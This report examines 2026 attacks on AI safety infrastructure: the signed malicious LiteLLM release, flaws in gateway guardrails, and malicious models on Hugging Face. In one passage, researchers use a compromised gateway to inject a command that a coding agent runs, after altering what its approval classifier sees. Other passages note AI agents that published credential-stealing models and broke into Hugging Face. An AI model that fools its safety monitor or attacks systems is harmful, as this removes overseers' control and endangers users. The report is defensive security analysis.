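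When a Python application loads a library, the library's code runs in the same *process*, or running program, as the application. All the code in a process shares its memory and permissions, and Python has no reliable barrier between packages. A validator's verdict is a value in that memory until the application acts on it, so malicious code in the same process could interfere with the verdict as well as steal the application's keys. *PyPI*, an entry on the library by Safety, a company that tracks unsafe packages, warns that the malicious code could do anything on the machine that the application had permission to do.

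The CVE record rates both the potential loss of secrets and the potential damage to the integrity of data and software as high. These ratings describe what an attacker could have done and are not evidence that anyone altered a verdict.

A guardrail that runs on a separate server is better protected because malicious code in the application can't access the server's memory. But the application still has to act on the server's result, so a compromised application could let a harmful answer through.

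The project said in its advisory that it had seen no requests to its servers from version 0.10.1 in its *telemetry*, the information that installed software sends back to its makers. This is weak evidence that few people ran the malicious version, since we might expect some of their installations to have contacted those servers. It doesn't show that nobody ran it, because an installation that never contacted the servers would not appear in the data.

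It also can't show whether the malware stole anything. The second program came from the attackers' website, so the project's servers would not have recorded the download or any stolen credentials sent to the attackers. The project reviewed its system and access logs and found no evidence that user data had been taken "through our systems". That review covered the project's servers, but the main danger was on users' machines.

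The advisory, as OSV reproduces it, also doesn't mention any check of the validators on Guardrails Hub. The attacker had a token that worked in several of the organisation's repositories, so it would be useful to know whether any of them held validators and whether anyone had changed those validators. The same campaign hit Grafana Labs, a maker of monitoring software, through TanStack, and Grafana Labs did address whether its own code had been changed. It brought in investigators from Mandiant, who found "no evidence of code tampering" in its public code or in the repositories behind its products.

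Replacing version 0.10.1 with a safe version removes the 15 added lines, but it may leave behind whatever the second program installed or changed. Rebuilding the machine, including the validators, from clean copies is safer, as it was after the LiteLLM attack.

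## The signed malicious LiteLLM release of October 2026

On 21 October 2026, an attacker who had taken over LiteLLM's release pipeline used it to build, sign and publish version 1.107.0, which stole users' credentials. The malicious version therefore carried the genuine signature that LiteLLM had been encouraging users to check since the spring. The attackers in March had stolen a publishing key and uploaded their files without using the pipeline.

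LiteLLM published its explanation two days later, in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026). Mateo Wang, an engineer at the company, and Oliver Jensen, its director of security, trace the attack to a mistake in May.

### From a leaked key to a malicious release

LiteLLM had built an experimental platform for running coding agents, which are AI systems that write and change software. On 27 May 2026, the company accidentally put a configuration file containing the platform's master key in a public GitHub repository. Its staff quickly noticed, overwrote the change and identified the exposed keys they needed to revoke, but they never revoked the master key.

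Overwriting the change did little by itself, because anyone who had copied the key still had it, and GitHub often keeps an overwritten version available to people who know its address. Revoking the key would have made every copy useless.

On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, an attacker used the key to enter the platform and took a GitHub access token from it. The token belonged to the account that owned LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, so the attacker gained owner rights over all the company's repositories. GitHub normally requires owners to confirm their identity again before they make sensitive changes, but not when someone uses this kind of token.

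The attacker used the token to collect more credentials, which took about two minutes that evening, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). The attacker ran workflows in two of LiteLLM's repositories to extract the secrets stored there, including the GitHub tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights, and deleted the records of both runs minutes later. Wang and Jensen write that the attacker also got into several other internal systems and mainly looked there for keys to AI models.

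Eleven days later, the attacker changed a setting so that the release pipeline fetched LiteLLM's code from the attacker's copy of the repository. The copy belonged to an account called Berri-AI, while the official repository belongs to BerriAI. The pipeline published the code from the copy like any other release.

People outside the company could see that the release did not match LiteLLM's public code. Singh (2026) compared the two for SafeDep in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*. The tag for version 1.107.0 pointed to code labeled version 1.108.0. The release was based on a later state of the code, and the malicious addition was not in the public repository.

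### How long users were exposed

The Hacker News gives most of the times below, and Wang and Jensen say when LiteLLM found out.

| Time on 21 October (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker overrides the restrictions on the pipeline and redirects it |
| 11:39 | Version 1.107.0 appears on PyPI |
| 11:46 | The Docker images appear |
| 11:53 | The attacker starts deleting the records of the release |
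| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reports the attack |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM becomes aware of the malicious release |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the version |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing or replacing the Docker images |

The malicious version was available on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes, and as a Docker image for 2 hours and 34 minutes. Machluf, an outsider, reported it 27 minutes after it first appeared, so most of the exposure came after the report. The release came out at about 4:40 a.m. Pacific time, and LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove the Docker images.

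Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image had escaped the March attack, but in October the compromised pipeline built that image too. The malicious image reached anyone who started version 1.107.0 during those hours, or who used the latest, main-latest or main-stable tags, which move automatically to newer releases. Customers who had chosen main-stable for better-tested software received the malicious version as soon as everyone else. The attack did not reach customers who had pinned an earlier version or used LiteLLM's private enterprise release.

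Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites an estimate by the cloud security company Wiz that people and build systems downloaded the package about 49,000 times. That is roughly 470 downloads a minute, compared with about 780 a minute in March. The rate may have been lower because more users were pinning LiteLLM or delaying updates by October. But the March figure came from PyPI, which may have counted downloads differently from Wiz.

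Within about four and a half hours of the upload, Wiz saw the attacker using the stolen credentials to try to find out which AI models the victims' Amazon cloud accounts could use. Criminals who do this usually then run the models at the victims' expense. By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

The release also installed a backdoor, and its code ran whenever Python started, even for programs that never used LiteLLM, so installing a clean version over it was not enough. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a summary on a Korean forum for PyTorch users, tells victims to delete the malicious files first, then install version 1.106.2 and replace every secret the machine could access.

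There is no sign that the attacker tampered with any guardrails. Singh found only five edited files in the source copy of the release, four of which had the same harmless edit as earlier releases. LiteLLM's guardrail code was probably unchanged, although, as in March, the backdoor could have changed it later.

### What became of the defences added after March

LiteLLM rebuilt its pipeline after the March attack. Dholakia, in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, lists five changes.

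| Change made after March | What it did in October |
|---|---|
| Isolated environments for security scans and tests | It did not apply, because the attacker did not get in through a scanner |
| A separate repository for releases | It held until the attacker used the owner's token |
| Trusted Publishing on PyPI | It left no publishing key to steal, but it gave the hijacked pipeline a temporary key as usual |
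| Docker version tags that nobody can move | It did not apply, because the attacker published a new version |
| Signed Docker images | It gave the malicious image a valid signature |

The separate release repository came closest to stopping the attack. The attacker first tried to redirect the pipeline by proposing a change and getting it approved, but LiteLLM tightly restricted who could approve changes there, and the attempt failed. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions. Wang and Jensen call this a noisier approach, because such actions stand out in GitHub's records. Someone watching those records would have had at least half an hour to react before the release appeared, but these events took place between three and just after four in the morning, Pacific time.

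Trusted Publishing probably led the attacker to go through the pipeline, because there was no stored key to steal. That took more steps and left more evidence, but it also made the release look more authentic.

The isolated environments only kept security scanners away from the publishing credentials. On 10 October, other workflows could still read two engineers' GitHub tokens. One principle in Dholakia's announcement was to reduce the number of sensitive values the pipeline could access, which LiteLLM had evidently not finished doing.

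In March LiteLLM also planned to add SLSA provenance records to its pipeline. These could have exposed the October release if they named the source of the code, because the address would have included the extra hyphen in Berri-AI. A program comparing the addresses would have caught the hyphen even if a person missed it. Records that named only the repository running the pipeline would have looked normal, because that repository was genuine.

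### Why two approvals were no better than one

LiteLLM also had a defence that did not depend on anything stored online. An authorised engineer normally had to start each release, and a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office then had to approve it. An attacker elsewhere who stole an engineer's token would still be unable to approve a release.

Earlier in the week of the attack, LiteLLM relaxed this rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. It wanted to publish more often for a while and to add bug fixes to older versions. In September, according to LiteLLM, one customer's gateways had repeatedly run out of memory because of a bug that LiteLLM had fixed in its newer code but not yet in the version the customer was running.

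The attacker started the malicious release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's. The attacker had held both tokens since 10 October but used them to publish only after LiteLLM had relaxed the rule. The timing may be a coincidence, though someone with an owner's access could probably have seen the change.

Requiring credentials from two people makes theft much harder only if stealing one credential does not help the attacker steal the other. Suppose an attacker has a 1 in 100 chance of stealing any one engineer's token. The chance of stealing two engineers' tokens is 1 in 10,000 if the thefts are independent, but still 1 in 100 if the tokens are in the same place, because a thief who finds one also finds the other. LiteLLM's case was much closer to the second, because the attacker collected both tokens in the same two minutes.

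The relaxed rule still offered some protection against a careless or dishonest engineer, who would have needed a colleague to agree, but very little against an intruder with both tokens. GitHub could check that two accounts had taken part, but not whether the same person was using them. Allowing any two engineers also gave the attacker more choice, since a team of ten has 45 possible pairs.

Wang and Jensen point out that the attacker could have relaxed or removed the device requirement with the owner's token anyway. They think the attacker used the engineers' tokens to avoid drawing attention in the audit logs. This seems right, since the attacker had already overridden the restrictions on the release repository that morning. Keeping the device requirement may not have prevented the release, but it would have forced the attacker to make another change that somebody might have noticed.

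A stronger version of the rule would also require the device for any change to the rule. Otherwise, an attacker who takes over an account that can switch off the approval process can bypass it.

### The token that the coding agents used

The platform held a GitHub token so that its agents could send *pull requests*, which are proposed changes that other people can review before accepting. LiteLLM gave the platform an unrestricted token from the organisation owner's account, although sending pull requests requires only limited access. It could have created a separate account for the agents with restricted permissions.

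A leaked key was enough to get into the platform, which was useful to the attacker because it stored a powerful credential. Nothing in Wang and Jensen's account suggests that an AI agent misbehaved.

Coding agents make this kind of mistake easier. An engineer proposing a change can log in with a second factor, such as a code on a phone. A background agent needs a credential that works without anyone present. Copying an engineer's existing token is quick, but gives the agent all of that token's rights. LiteLLM had reason to want its agents running quickly. On the day of the leak, it published a blog post about a background agent it had built to cover 30 percent of its backlog.

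A restricted token would have limited the damage because, unlike the owner's token, it would not have allowed the thief to switch off the protections on the release repository. The theft could still have caused harm, since a proposed change can sometimes reach secrets before anyone reviews it, as happened at TanStack in May.

Companies often protect experimental projects less carefully than the systems that publish their software. LiteLLM spent the spring separating its release repository from the rest of its code, then gave an experimental platform a token with full control over both. By October, LiteLLM was promoting a newer coding agent, Moyai. Old experiments are easy to forget, and an intruder is likely to go unnoticed in one that few people use.

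### Corrections to the first account

LiteLLM posted updates while it was still investigating, and some of them were wrong. At 20:30 UTC on the day of the attack, it said it believed it had identified how the attacker got in. The Korean summary preserves an early version of this explanation, in which the attacker took developers' GitHub tokens from the logs of an internal LiteLLM system exposed to the internet. LiteLLM had not yet confirmed the original point of entry.

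Wang and Jensen replaced this account on 23 October. The owner's token had come from the agent platform, and the engineers' tokens had come from workflows that the attacker ran with it. LiteLLM left its original statements online and added a note saying that some were inaccurate or incomplete. This keeps an honest record of the investigation but doesn't correct copies elsewhere. The first account would lead other companies to check their logs for tokens, while the second would lead them to check for keys they had forgotten to revoke and for agents with too much access.

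LiteLLM also said in its first report that the attacker had to get past "multiple independent security controls", a phrase that Martin repeated on 26 October. By Wang and Jensen's account, one token could override the restrictions on both the code and the approval of a release, so the controls were not independent in practice.

### What LiteLLM changed afterwards

LiteLLM first blocked further image publishing. When it suspected that the attacker controlled its GitHub accounts, it removed every member from the organisation except one account it was confident was safe. It then began revoking every token connected with its internal systems and suppliers, including those the attacker was not known to have reached. Revoking every token deals with the immediate cause of the attack and is safer than working from a list of exposed keys. In May, the company correctly identified the keys to revoke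 but failed to revoke one of them.

LiteLLM replaced its image-signing key on 23 October. According to LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide*, users should now trust signatures made with the old key only on images released before version 1.107.0. After March, LiteLLM had recommended that users pin their signature checks to the old key. Users who did so must update those checks, which would still accept the malicious image.

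Since 15 November, LiteLLM has signed its releases through Sigstore, which leaves no stored key to steal. This would not have stopped the October attack, because the attacker used LiteLLM's real release workflow. Sigstore's certificate would have named the right workflow, and the release would have passed verification.

Sigstore's public log would have been more useful. The attacker deleted the records of the release within 15 minutes of publishing it, but could not have secretly deleted the log entry. An engineer alerted to each new entry could have noticed a release that nobody at LiteLLM had planned. However, Google Cloud's built-in signature check cannot verify signatures made with the new method, so customers who relied on that check have to use another tool.

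Other changes address different risks. On 27 October, LiteLLM (2026) announced a private registry, available from 12 November, that gives organisations fixes for the most severe vulnerabilities before the company publishes them. LiteLLM argues that once a fix is public, attackers can use AI agents to work out how to exploit the flaw before users have time to upgrade. The worry is reasonable, but the October attacker did not need a flaw in LiteLLM's software. Users of the public version will also get the most urgent fixes later than some other organisations, although LiteLLM says it will still publish all of them.

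On 2 November, LiteLLM announced changes to its release schedule and a trial of a version that it would support for longer. If these measures reduce the need for hurried releases, they may also reduce the temptation to relax the approval rule again. On 23 November, LiteLLM announced that the security company Trail of Bits had helped harden its software and that more fixes were coming.

Revoking the tokens removed the attacker's access, but preventing a similar attack requires changes to how LiteLLM manages credentials, which better signatures cannot replace. Someone has to confirm that a leaked key no longer works before the company treats the leak as resolved. Coding agents need their own accounts with limited rights, and no single owner should be able to disable the release protections.

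LiteLLM's guide advises users to pin images by hash and to avoid the `latest` tag in production. Anyone who had followed that advice, or who had waited at least three hours before installing a new version, would have avoided the malicious October release without having to judge whether its signature was trustworthy.

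## Flaws in the guardrail and logging features of AI gateways

In 2026, researchers also found serious flaws in safety tool releases that nobody had tampered with. The developers had made mistakes in the features that check requests, log them or decide who may send them.

### What a gateway and its logs contain

An organisation that puts its guardrails in the gateway can write its rules once instead of building them into every application. The gateway is also a convenient place to keep logs, because every request passes through it. *Breaking LiteLLM*, Obsidian Security's study of the LiteLLM gateway, notes that the prompts and answers can include personal data, source code and passwords that employees have pasted into a chat.

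LiteLLM encrypts the model providers' keys in its database, but the decryption secret is on the gateway's server, so an attacker who controls the server can read all the keys.

Many organisations send their logs to a separate monitoring tool, which then needs as much protection as the gateway. GitLab's *CVE-2025-0330* (2025) describes a flaw in LiteLLM 1.52.1 that leaked keys for the monitoring tool Langfuse when the gateway failed to read a team's settings. Anyone with those keys could access the Langfuse project that stored all the organisation's requests.

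### A guardrail feature that could run any code

LiteLLM lets administrators write their own guardrails in Python, which the gateway runs on its server. A sandbox was supposed to isolate this code, but the code could escape it and do anything the gateway could do, including read its keys. Obsidian and another security company, X41 D-Sec, found this flaw independently.

Obsidian also found two flaws in how LiteLLM checked users' permissions. Together they let an ordinary user reach functions reserved for administrators, including custom guardrails, and then become an administrator. Obsidian rated the combination 9.9 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale.

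Obsidian reported the flaws on 19 February 2026. Five days later, LiteLLM's developers limited the guardrail functions to administrators, but an administrator could still escape the sandbox. X41 D-Sec's *Guardrail Sandbox Escape in LiteLLM* came out on 9 April, before a complete fix was available. The advisory's emailed copy said users could protect themselves in the meantime but, as Solar Designer (2026) pointed out in a reply, it didn't list any way to do so. The developers replaced the sandbox on 15 April. Version 1.83.14-stable, released ten days later, was the first to contain every fix.

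A company relying on Red Hat's *CVE-2026-59821* could easily have stopped upgrading too soon. The entry, which covers creating and updating guardrails, recommends version 1.82.0 or later. That version extended an existing safety check to these operations, but X41 later showed how to bypass it. Ordinary users of 1.82.0 could also still make themselves administrators.

Red Hat rates the severity of this flaw at 7.2, while LiteLLM rates it at 2.1 in its advisory. They used different versions of the scale, but they also seem to disagree about how much an administrator's access already allows. The low score makes sense if the gateway's administrators control the whole server anyway. Red Hat's score is more useful to a company where different teams manage guardrails and servers.

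Anyone with an administrator's credentials can take control of the traffic, even on a patched gateway, so Obsidian recommends giving those credentials only to people trusted with the whole server.

Obsidian's researchers also connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to a model through a gateway they had compromised. The gateway replaced the model's answer with an instruction to run a command, and the agent ran the command on the developer's computer. Claude Code was in a mode that requires a classifier to approve each action, but the classifier's information also passed through the gateway, where the researchers altered it to make the command look acceptable.

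The classifier's results were therefore falsely reassuring, even though nobody had changed the classifier. Obsidian doesn't report any attacker doing this. To protect against it, an organisation would need to run the safety check over a connection that the gateway cannot alter.

Upgrading would not remove anything an attacker had already installed. Obsidian advises users to review every custom guardrail, since an attacker could have added one that ran on each request. It also warns about *callbacks*, another kind of add-on code that can also do this. Callbacks loaded from the configuration file don't appear in LiteLLM's control panel, so an administrator who looks only there would miss a malicious one.

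### Secrets in guardrail logs

On 18 March 2026, LiteLLM reported that its guardrail logs could contain users' secret keys. Applications usually send their key in a *header*, a short field that accompanies the request. Some custom guardrails returned the whole request along with their verdict, and LiteLLM logged everything they returned, including the headers.

The keys could appear in LiteLLM's spending records, which administrators can see, and in any monitoring tool that received the guardrail data. Someone allowed to view only performance data could therefore have found and used a colleague's key. The bug did not let outsiders into the gateway or change any model's answers.

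LiteLLM fixed the bug in version 1.82.3 and told customers to replace any keys that might be in their logs. It lists the duration as unknown and does not say which version introduced the bug, so customers can't tell how far back to search their logs. The advice to install "1.82.3+" also became risky six days later, when attackers published the malicious versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8.

Braintrust, which makes a monitoring tool for AI applications, has described two similar bugs in its own software. Its Python package could store model providers' keys in the records of calls made through LiteLLM. This bug affected versions 0.2.0 to 0.27.x, and version 0.28.0 fixed it. Its JavaScript package could store the keys of applications built with Anthropic's agent software. This bug affected versions 0.4.0 to 3.23.0, and version 3.23.1 fixed it. Both bugs affected only applications that passed a key directly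 in the call. Upgrading did not remove the stored keys, so customers still had to replace them.

The fix for Braintrust's Python package deals with the underlying problem well, because the package now records only settings on Braintrust's list of known safe ones. A program that instead looks for secrets to remove can miss those with unfamiliar names or remove only part of a secret. Intruder, a vulnerability-tracking site, lists an older flaw in LiteLLM 1.44.9, which masked only the first five characters of each key in its logs.

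Braintrust suggests temporarily storing keys in environment variables to keep them out of its records, since its software did not record keys that LiteLLM read from there. But Microsoft (2026) warns against storing providers' keys in a gateway's environment variables, because it has seen attackers search them. Microsoft prefers a dedicated secret store. However, an application that fetched a key from the store and passed it directly in the call could still have triggered Braintrust's bugs.

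### Gateway flaws that attackers exploited

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a public list of flaws that attackers have exploited and gives federal agencies a deadline to deal with each one. In 2026 it added three flaws in LiteLLM and one in Starlette, a web framework that LiteLLM uses. The details come from the US National Vulnerability Database entries *CVE-2026-42208 Detail* and *CVE-2026-42271 Detail*, eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026), and LiteLLM's security notices (2026).

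| Flaw | What it allowed | LiteLLM versions affected | Fixed in | Added to CISA's list | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-42208 | Outsiders could read the gateway's database and perhaps change it | 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 | 1.83.7 | 8 May | 11 May |
| CVE-2026-42271 | Any user with a key could run commands on the server | 1.74.2 to 1.83.6 | 1.83.7 | 8 June | 22 June |
| CVE-2026-59822 | Outsiders could use tools connected to the gateway | Before 1.84.0 | 1.84.0 | 2 September | 16 September |
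| CVE-2026-48710 (Starlette) | Outsiders could reach management functions in some configurations | Before 1.84.0 | 1.84.0 | 2 September | 16 September |

The first flaw was in the code that checks users' keys, so an attacker did not need a valid key to exploit it. *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (Paganini, 2026) reports that attacks began within days of the flaw becoming public in late April. That speed supports LiteLLM's later argument for giving some customers the most urgent fixes before publishing them.

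Microsoft investigated a break-in at one LiteLLM gateway. It thinks the attackers probably got in through the exposed gateway, and says the evidence is consistent with the second and fourth flaws in the table. The attackers collected the gateway's master key and its keys to model providers, then used a stolen database password to copy the keys LiteLLM had issued to users. They also installed a cryptocurrency miner and left themselves a way to return. Microsoft does not report any change to guardrails.

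In another case, attackers altered RAGFlow, a tool that helps models answer questions using an organisation's documents. Their code captured the key whenever someone connected a new model provider. It also suppressed its own errors, so the application would keep working if the theft failed.

Some organisations may have been exposed without knowing they used LiteLLM. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-42271* says the company includes the gateway in its Ansible Automation Platform and OpenShift AI products.

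LiteLLM's many advisories don't show that it is less secure than its competitors. After the March attack, its developers hired outside auditors and began paying researchers who reported serious flaws, so people were looking harder for flaws. Attackers are also interested in other AI software. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attacks on decoy systems the company had set up, including attacks on AI agent software and on servers that connect models to tools.

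### When a check fails

The third flaw in CISA's table was an accidental case of failing open. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-59822 Detail*, when LiteLLM could not validate a key on one route, it could replace the failed result with an empty identity and let the request continue. GitLab's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026) says that an outsider could then list and use the connected tools. A gateway should have no reason to fail open here, because the check is meant to stop invalid keys.

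The choice is harder for content filters, and the Azure, Vigil Guard and Fiddler filters described earlier have different defaults.

An operator might choose to fail open because failing closed blocks mostly harmless messages. Suppose again that a service receives 10,000 messages a day, of which one in 1,000 is harmful, and its filter goes down for an hour, during which about 417 messages arrive. Failing open would let through 0.4 harmful messages on average, while failing closed would block about 416 harmless ones. Failing closed is worth it only if letting through one harmful message does more damage than blocking 999 harmless ones.

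One message to an agent that can delete files or transfer money could easily do that much damage. But the calculation assumes that outages occur independently of the messages. If an attacker causes an outage or waits for one, then sends 500 harmful messages, more than half of that hour's traffic is harmful.

Protective features can cause outages. In August 2026, LiteLLM's developers began masking credentials in the gateway's records of failed requests, a sensible precaution after the leak in March. But according to LiteLLM's incident reports (2026), a bug in version 1.100.0 made the masked record roughly double in size with each retry, so ten retries would make it about a thousand times larger. In September, the bug crashed one customer's gateways, and users received thousands of errors. The crash also required a model provider and a supporting database to be unavailable at the same time.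 Version 1.100.1 fixed the bug.

Setting a guardrail to fail closed, so that an error in a check blocks the request, doesn't help if the check skips the request without returning an error. Two of LiteLLM's checks, a list of banned words and a connection to Microsoft's content-safety service, skipped ordinary chat requests in this way. VulDB's *Submit #811288*, a researcher's report of the flaw, explains that both checks looked for a label that these requests did not carry. OSV's *CVE-2026-12797* (2026) lists versions up to 1.82.5 as affected.

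Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12797* says that administrators "believe their blocklist and content-safety checks are active". Red Hat gives the flaw a severity score of only 4.3, and OSV's entry gives 2.1, while the flaw that exposed LiteLLM's database scored 9.3. The low scores are partly reasonable because the flaw doesn't let anyone steal keys or run code. But a company that fixes flaws in order of severity might fix this one last, even if it relies on the banned-word list to keep its chatbot safe.

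Customers noticed another silent LiteLLM bug in July because it raised their bills. Versions 1.91.0 and 1.91.1 broke a feature that makes some requests cheaper by reusing earlier work. The answers were still correct and no error messages appeared, but the customers who reported the bug were spending two to three times as much. A filter that stops scanning does not raise the bill in this way, and answers may even arrive slightly faster.

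An operator could have found the banned-word flaw by sending one banned word through the ordinary chat route and checking whether the gateway blocked it. The test is worth repeating after every upgrade, because a new version can break a check that used to work.

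## Code that loads models, and the scanners that check it

A program has to open a model's files before anyone can test the model or put a filter around it. With pickle and some other formats, opening a file can run code hidden in it. Safety teams are especially exposed because their job includes testing models from unknown publishers. Scanners look for hidden code, but they miss some of it and often raise false alarms.

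### Why opening a model can run code

A pickle file stores a model as instructions that Python runs one by one to rebuild it. Most are routine, such as making a list or adding a number to it. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that others make Python fetch a function by name and run it on inputs given in the file. Harmless models need these instructions too, because library functions have to assemble some of their parts. But whoever creates the file can also name functions that run commands on the computer, and Python will call them while it is still loading the file.

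Pickle is still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were less than a year old and had more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found 9,544 pickle-based files in 929 of them (9.3 percent). The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular file had 7.2 million downloads a month.

Some models also come with their own code. A new kind of model may need code that the standard loader lacks, so the publisher adds Python files to the repository and points the loader to them in the model's settings. In Hugging Face's software, the user permits this with the `trust_remote_code` option, and in doing so trusts whatever code the repository contains.

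ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an attack that used this option. The software security company JFrog investigated the attack. On 24 November 2026, an AI agent published a fake Llama model whose files stole credentials. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine and exposed its API key and database password. Five hours later, the same account published another malicious model under a new name. This model had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of an outside victim.

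The option protects users only if the loader enforces it. In July 2026, *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported three flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models. The flaws let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it, despite the safeguard. A month earlier, *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) reported another Hugging Face flaw that let malicious models run code.

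PyTorch's torch.hub function loads a model together with code from the model's repository. Up to version 2.10, it displayed a warning about unfamiliar repositories but loaded them anyway. According to NewReleases' *pypi torch 2.11.0*, it now requires the user to confirm before it runs code from a repository that is not on the trusted list.

### What safetensors leaves out

A safetensors file contains blocks of numbers and labels that describe them, with no instructions for the loader to run. The loader also rejects a file if the blocks listed in it do not fill it exactly, which prevents anyone from adding a hidden program at the end.

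These protections cover only the weights file. The same repository can also contain Python files and usually contains a *chat template*, a small program that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. Someone who changes the template can add instructions that the user never sees.

Safetensors files can also carry *metadata*, which is descriptive information about the model. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT EXDIR 101* warns that some loading libraries use part of this metadata to decide which function to run. The file is harmless until such a library reads it.

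Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, found this weakness in three open-source libraries: NVIDIA's NeMo, Salesforce's Uni2TS, and FlexTok, which researchers at Apple and a Swiss university created. All three passed the model's metadata to Hydra, a tool that builds whatever object its settings specify, without adequately limiting which objects the metadata could specify.

TechRadar's *Python libraries used in top AI and ML tools hacked* says the researchers found the flaws around April 2025 and the owners fixed them all by the middle of the year. The word "hacked" in the headline is misleading, because the article says nobody had seen an attack by December 2025. The threat intelligence company Q-Feeds says NeMo version 2.3.2 contains the fix. CybersecAsia reports that more than 700 models use NeMo's format and that Hugging Face had no prominent warning for models in NeMo or safetensors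 formats. A user who chose safetensors to avoid malicious code could therefore have been exposed to it without a prominent warning.

Girnus (2025), in *CVE-2025-23298*, found an ordinary pickle flaw in another NVIDIA library, Transformers4Rec, which is part of the Merlin software. The library loaded saved models unsafely, so a malicious file could have given an attacker full control of the machine.

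### Malicious models on public hubs

In February 2024, JFrog researchers disclosed that about 100 models on Hugging Face contained malicious code. Around 20 percent of the models they flagged opened a connection that let an attacker control the user's computer, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, an article about the findings. JFrog acknowledged that other security researchers may have uploaded some of the models as tests.

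More recently, in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) ran their scanner, ModelShield, on 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026. It found 41 malicious models, or about one in 2,600. It found none among 30,000 models on ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle, two other public hubs.

The researchers describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware. One was presented as a version of Qwen2, a Chinese language model. The file was 10.2 kilobytes, but the weights for that version would have needed about 300 megabytes. It was downloaded 108 times in three days, and none of Hugging Face's scanners flagged it.

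Pluto Security reported in October that attackers had also used fake copies of Qwen2. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму*, writes that many fake copies on Hugging Face mined cryptocurrency on users' computers. One of the most popular fakes contained no neural network. A user who tried to chat with it would have noticed this quickly, but only after the code had run.

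The most complete search so far, reported in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), covered only the GGUF format. On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models, with 2,428 downloads in total. The "victims" in the title are downloads, and one person may download a model several times.

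An account called Mir2k published two of the five malicious models on Hugging Face. It hid Windows malware in a part of the model file that loaders ignore. A few days later, it changed the chat templates so that the models asked users to run a command that started the malware. Anyone who read the templates when the models first appeared would have found nothing wrong with them. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that Hugging Face disabled all five models, although a copy of one was still available on Ollama, another place to download models.

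Popularity is poor evidence that a model is safe. Claw Times describes a fake OpenAI repository that showed 244,000 downloads and likes from 667 accounts. HiddenLayer found that most of those accounts were probably automated and that the download count may also have been inflated.

These attackers all had to persuade people to download a new model, but an intruder who could alter a trusted model on the hub would not need to. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its production systems through a malicious dataset. *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the company had no evidence that the intruder had modified public models.

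### PyTorch's restricted mode

PyTorch can open pickle files in a restricted mode that allows only functions on an approved list. For years, users had to switch this mode on themselves. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change* announced that the mode would become the default in version 2.6, and cited an attack by a ByteDance intern as a recent example of the danger of pickle. Version 2.6 came out on 29 January 2025, according to *Weekly Project News*.

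On 18 April 2025, PyTorch's developers disclosed that the restricted mode had not been safe either. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) says that in version 2.5.1 and earlier, a malicious model could run code even when the mode was on. OSV rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. According to a copy of the advisory in cert.dk's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025), Ji'an Zhou, who found the flaw, pointed out that PyTorch's documentation presented the mode as safe.

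The flaw mainly endangered careful users. Someone who knew that ordinary loading was unsafe might otherwise have refused a stranger's file, but opened it in the restricted mode because the documentation recommended it. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports that version 2.6.0 contains the fix. That version came out 11 weeks before the disclosure, so users who updated promptly were already safe, but those who had pinned an older version were still exposed.

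Restricted loading also blocks some harmless models, because an approved list rarely covers every function that such models use. The research tool PickleBall, which builds a separate list for each library, rejected 51 of 252 harmless models in its own evaluation. Qin and colleagues note that it rejected 36 of the 51 models in that set from YOLO, a popular family of image-recognition models.

When a new restriction in an update stops a program from loading its models, the quickest repair is to turn the restriction off. The GitHub contributor vviitani-amd proposed this for fairseq, Meta's language-processing toolkit, so that it would work with PyTorch 2.6 as it had with earlier versions. The change would bring back the old risk for people who use fairseq and assume that PyTorch's new default protects them.

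### Who scans models and what they look for

Hugging Face scans every file in a repository each time the repository changes. It runs ClamAV, a general antivirus program, and PickleScan, which, according to JFrog, Hugging Face built with Microsoft. It also shows results from JFrog and from Protect AI, whose *4M Models Scanned* reports on more than four million models. VirusTotal (2025), a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, announced in October 2025 that its results would also appear on the site.

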